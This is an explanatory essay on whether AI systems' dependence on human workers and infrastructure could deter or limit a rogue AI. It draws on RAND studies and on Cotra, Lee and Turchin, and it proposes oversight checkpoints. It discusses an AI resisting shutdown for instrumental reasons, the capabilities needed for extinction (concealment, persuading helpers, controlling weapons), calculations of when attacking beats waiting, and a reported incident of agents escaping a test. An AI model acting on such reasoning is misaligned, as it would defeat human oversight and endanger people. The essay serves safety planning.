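An AI can have a reason to resist being switched off even if it has no fear of death. An AI tasked with keeping a power grid running for ten years will fail if somebody switches it off in the second year, so staying on becomes part of the task. The same applies to almost any long-term goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and obtaining resources. An AI that only answered one question at a time would have much less reason to resist.

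Yamakawa adds that designers may deliberately build self-preservation into some machines, such as those meant for deep space or the battlefield. He worked out his list of cases partly by questioning ChatGPT, so it describes possibilities and is not evidence of how AI systems behave.

### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Together with an engineer and a mathematician, he tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They counted only complete extinction, because a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

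| Scenario | What the team concluded |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not extinction, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads |
| Engineered diseases | The team could not rule out extinction, but the AI would have to reach communities that isolated themselves |
| Deliberate global warming with very powerful greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, although it is unclear how AI would help to bring it about |

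The team also concluded that an AI would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

An AI trying to kill everyone would need to operate without people, because the killing would take a long time. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The AI would have to keep finding survivors after most of the people who ran its power supply had died. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as saying that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" by then.

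This requirement fits the disease scenario better than the warming one. For deliberate warming, The Sociable lists only three minimum capabilities: the objective, large-scale manufacturing and concealment. The gases would stay in the atmosphere for hundreds of years or more, so the harm would continue after the AI had stopped. Dependence is therefore a weaker barrier to this kind of harm than to harm that needs constant work, although the AI would still need a great deal of industry to make the gases, and for now people run that industry.

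The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about such dangers, objected that a future AI would have no reason to keep to the three methods RAND examined. This is a fair criticism of any study that tries to list what a much more intelligent opponent might do. A method nobody has thought of would still face the maintenance problem if it took long enough, but might avoid it if it were quick.

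Vermeer favors research on AI safety and measures that would reduce the danger whoever caused it, such as fewer nuclear weapons and better pandemic surveillance. He does not conclude that people should stop developing AI, because they care a great deal about its benefits.

### Would the prospect of decay deter an AI?

Hardware decay can't deter an AI that does not care whether it survives. AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would also have much less reason to seek power or kill everyone. This is a good reply, but it leaves out some cases. An AI might follow the orders of a suicidal group, or wrongly believe that its robots could manage without people. It might also have a goal it could complete before its hardware failed.

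An AI with long-term goals would usually do better to wait. Suppose its robots would have a 20 per cent chance of keeping it going if people disappeared now, and a 90 per cent chance if they disappeared in ten years. Waiting would be the better gamble unless the AI put its risk of being permanently shut down in the meantime above about 78 per cent. At that level of risk, it would have a 22 per cent chance of avoiding shutdown and then a 90 per cent chance of being kept going, which is about 20 per cent overall.

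That sum also shows that deterrence and shutdown conflict. An AI that expects its overseers to switch it off for good tomorrow has little to lose by attacking today, however badly it needs people. Overseers might reduce the conflict by making shutdown reversible. For instance, they could store the AI's software and promise to run it again once it was safe, though this would help only if the AI believed the promise.

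Smaller disasters are much harder to deter. An AI could disable a stock exchange or a hospital's computers in minutes and still have all the workers it needed the next day. People could not stop it in time by refusing to supply parts, and even cutting the power could be too slow if the data centre had backup generators.

### Power without independence

The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection to RAND's study is that those who seize power rarely kill all their subjects. It gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which by its figures killed 1,150 people and led a country of 9 million to surrender. The Observatory argues that an AI could cause extinction after taking control, by any means and at any speed.

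Cotra also thinks an AI could take over the world and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work. She therefore warns against waiting until AI is self-sufficient to introduce safeguards.

Some writers find the same dependence reassuring. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, compare AI's need for people with people's need for the plants that produce oxygen. They expect a superintelligent AI to recognise this and try to preserve humanity. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* presents a similar view from the writer Gregory Stock, who thinks AI would have no need to get rid of people because they are so useful. But farmers find cattle useful too, and decide how they live. An AI that finds people useful has a reason to keep them alive, and perhaps also to make sure they can't stop working.

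An AI that ruled people but still needed their work would be vulnerable to them, because it would begin to fail if enough electricians and chip engineers refused to work. But somebody who refuses alone risks punishment and changes nothing, and even an organised refusal can go badly. When Dutch railway workers went on strike against the German occupation in 1944, the Germans ran trains with their own crews and blocked food shipments, which contributed to a famine.

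### How many people an AI needs

An AI's chance of successfully resisting shutdown depends partly on how many people it needs. In a debate in Asterisk, Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. Timothy B. Lee also thought an AI-run society would need tens of millions, although he was unsure of the number, because the work is spread across so many places. Somebody has to cut timber, climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables.

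Cotra worries about the point at which an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, because a few coerced people or willing defectors might then be enough. The world has more than 3 billion workers, so needing 3,000 of them instead of 30 million would reduce the share an AI needs from about one in a hundred to about one in a million. At $100,000 per worker, it would also reduce the annual cost from $3 trillion to $300 million, which many companies could afford.

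Lee doubts that an AI could get by with only a thousand human bodies while robots still needed people. By that point, he argues, it could replace those people with humanoids that broke down every week, and keep repairing them. If he is right, the stage that worries Cotra might be short, but that would be because the AI would soon need nobody.

The number also matters less than how easily the AI can replace those who refuse. Take 1,000 essential jobs, each of which ten people know how to do, and let each person have an even chance of refusing. The chance that every job still has at least one willing worker is

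(1 − 0.5¹⁰)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 38 per cent

If 20 people know how to do each job, the chance rises to 99.9 per cent. If only three do, it is practically zero. (The sum treats each refusal as independent, so it leaves out organised strikes, and it assumes that the willing workers can get to where the jobs are.)

An AI could enable more people to do a job by instructing them. Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would not put up with it. Chip engineers might therefore lose the power to stop an AI by refusing to work, long before people in general lose it.

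### Finding what to cut off

An AI can spread without robots, because it can run on any suitable computer it gains access to. In July 2026, according to the independent evaluator METR, about 700 OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated test joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. However, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems could not make humanity lose control. Axios says they would first have to get much better at skills including long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

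Copies of an AI on other people's computers would still depend on humans to maintain the hardware, but those humans might not know they were supporting an AI. A technician who replaces a server's failed power supply lets every program on that server keep running. Unless overseers know which machines the AI is using, they can end its support only by also ending support for everything else on a great many machines.

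Officials may not know at first that an AI is responsible for an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise asked players to act as senior American security officials during a global cyberattack. The players learned only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents. One of the main things they needed to know before shaping an international response was who was responsible. In a real attack of this kind, officials could spend that week not knowing whose power supply to cut.

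### What it would cost to cut it off

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a dangerous AI had spread around the world. He assumes the AI can already function without human maintainers, so technicians could not stop it by going on strike. All three options he examines could seriously damage society.

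| Option | Cost or danger to society | Likely effect on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulses can damage electronics | Massive damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear retaliation | Very uncertain, because buildings and surge protection shield equipment |
| Shutting down the Internet | Disruption to finance, traffic control, public safety and industry | Might slow its spread but would not remove it |
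| Releasing specialised AI programs to compete with it or hunt it | The programs could themselves get out of control | Unproven |

Electromagnetic pulses would be hard to use on a large scale. Vermeer estimates that one nuclear explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake these for the start of a war. The pulses might also do more harm to people's ability to respond than to the AI, which could restore itself from backups or use shielded robots.

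An Internet shutdown could have a similarly lopsided effect. One way to shut down the Internet is to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. People would struggle to reach websites without the names, but software can use the numbers directly.

Vermeer concludes that existing global tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis. His study does not cover local measures, but he says that if officials can identify specific targets, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than using nuclear weapons. An AI's dependence on people is most useful for enforcing shutdown when officials can identify such targets.

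Even a local power cut could hurt many people. Vermeer cites an estimate that data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, handled 50 to 70 per cent of all Internet traffic in 2016. If that was roughly right, switching them off would have caused trouble far beyond Virginia.

Officials may hesitate to cut power even when doing so is worth the cost. If a power cut would cost a region $10 billion and an uncontrolled AI would do $1 trillion of damage, the cut is worth making once the chance of that damage exceeds 1 per cent, provided it works. But at a 1 per cent chance, 99 cuts in 100 would be unnecessary. People who lost electricity could blame the officials, who would have no disaster to point to even when the cut had prevented one.

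Cutting an AI's power will probably do more harm as AI takes over more work. Once hospitals, banks and food suppliers rely on an AI, cutting its power would disrupt them too, even if the AI still needs people as much as ever. Overseers could limit the harm by giving AI data centres separate power lines and making sure that essential services can run without the data centres for a few weeks. These preparations would make a threat to cut the power more believable, and would also help in ordinary blackouts.

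### Time to notice a build-up

An AI that wanted to stop depending on people would have to build a great deal. Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks of human extinction, argues that an AI could kill everyone without using robots, but would then stop running when the electricity ran out. To rule a world without people, it would first need robots and factories that could operate without human help. Turchin expects chip plants to be the hardest part.

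In one of Turchin's scenarios, an AI takes control of a single country through human figureheads and builds robots there, which might take about a year. The robot industry would eventually have to grow to about the size of the world economy. Turchin thinks that would be hard to hide, and that other countries could attack before it was finished. Microscopic self-copying machines would be an exception, if they are possible, because an AI might make them quickly and without anyone noticing.

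AI Impacts argues that an AI could not be confident of running a grid or a chip plant until it had tried, and that people would notice the attempt much more easily than they could tell whether the AI was lying about its aims. Richards and colleagues likewise see each major step towards a fully automated economy as a point at which people can intervene. They wrote in 2023 that robotics was developing much more slowly than AI.

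But an AI may not need to hide its build-up, because people might see the number of robots grow and have no reason to object. If robots can maintain a data centre more cheaply than technicians can, companies will buy them and help with whatever the robots can't yet do. Meta's cable-swapping trials and UBTech's robot factory are small steps towards this, and both companies have ordinary commercial reasons for them. Cotra adds that an AI could manipulate or coerce people into providing what it needs, perhaps in secret.

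A checkpoint is therefore useful only if someone has set a limit in advance and has the authority to enforce it. The limit could be a minimum number of people that an AI needs. If the AI needed 30 million people at the start, overseers might set the minimum at one million and refuse to automate power or chipmaking beyond that point until they had better safeguards.

| How fast the number falls | Time until it reaches 1 million | Further time until it reaches 3,000 |
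|---|---|---|
| By half every year | 5 years | 8 years |
| By nine tenths every year | 18 months | 2½ years |

Even the faster decline would leave time to respond, but only if someone was tracking it. The limit would also have to apply in every country where an AI could build what it needed.

Yamakawa sees AI's dependence as something people can bargain with, and thinks they might deliberately delay its self-sufficiency to keep that advantage. But he warns that if an AI is meant to preserve itself, such a policy could entrench conflict between it and people. The AI would then have more reason to look for ways to end its dependence.

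Overseers can start looking for attempts at self-sufficiency before any AI is close to achieving it. Cotra suggests that an AI attempting a takeover in the near future would try to become more self-sufficient, and that people could watch for signs of this. Obvious signs to look for would be unexplained purchases of robots, generators and spare actuators. Orders for a single fleet of robots could look like normal trade, so an inspector would have to compare what a company buys with what its business can plausibly use.
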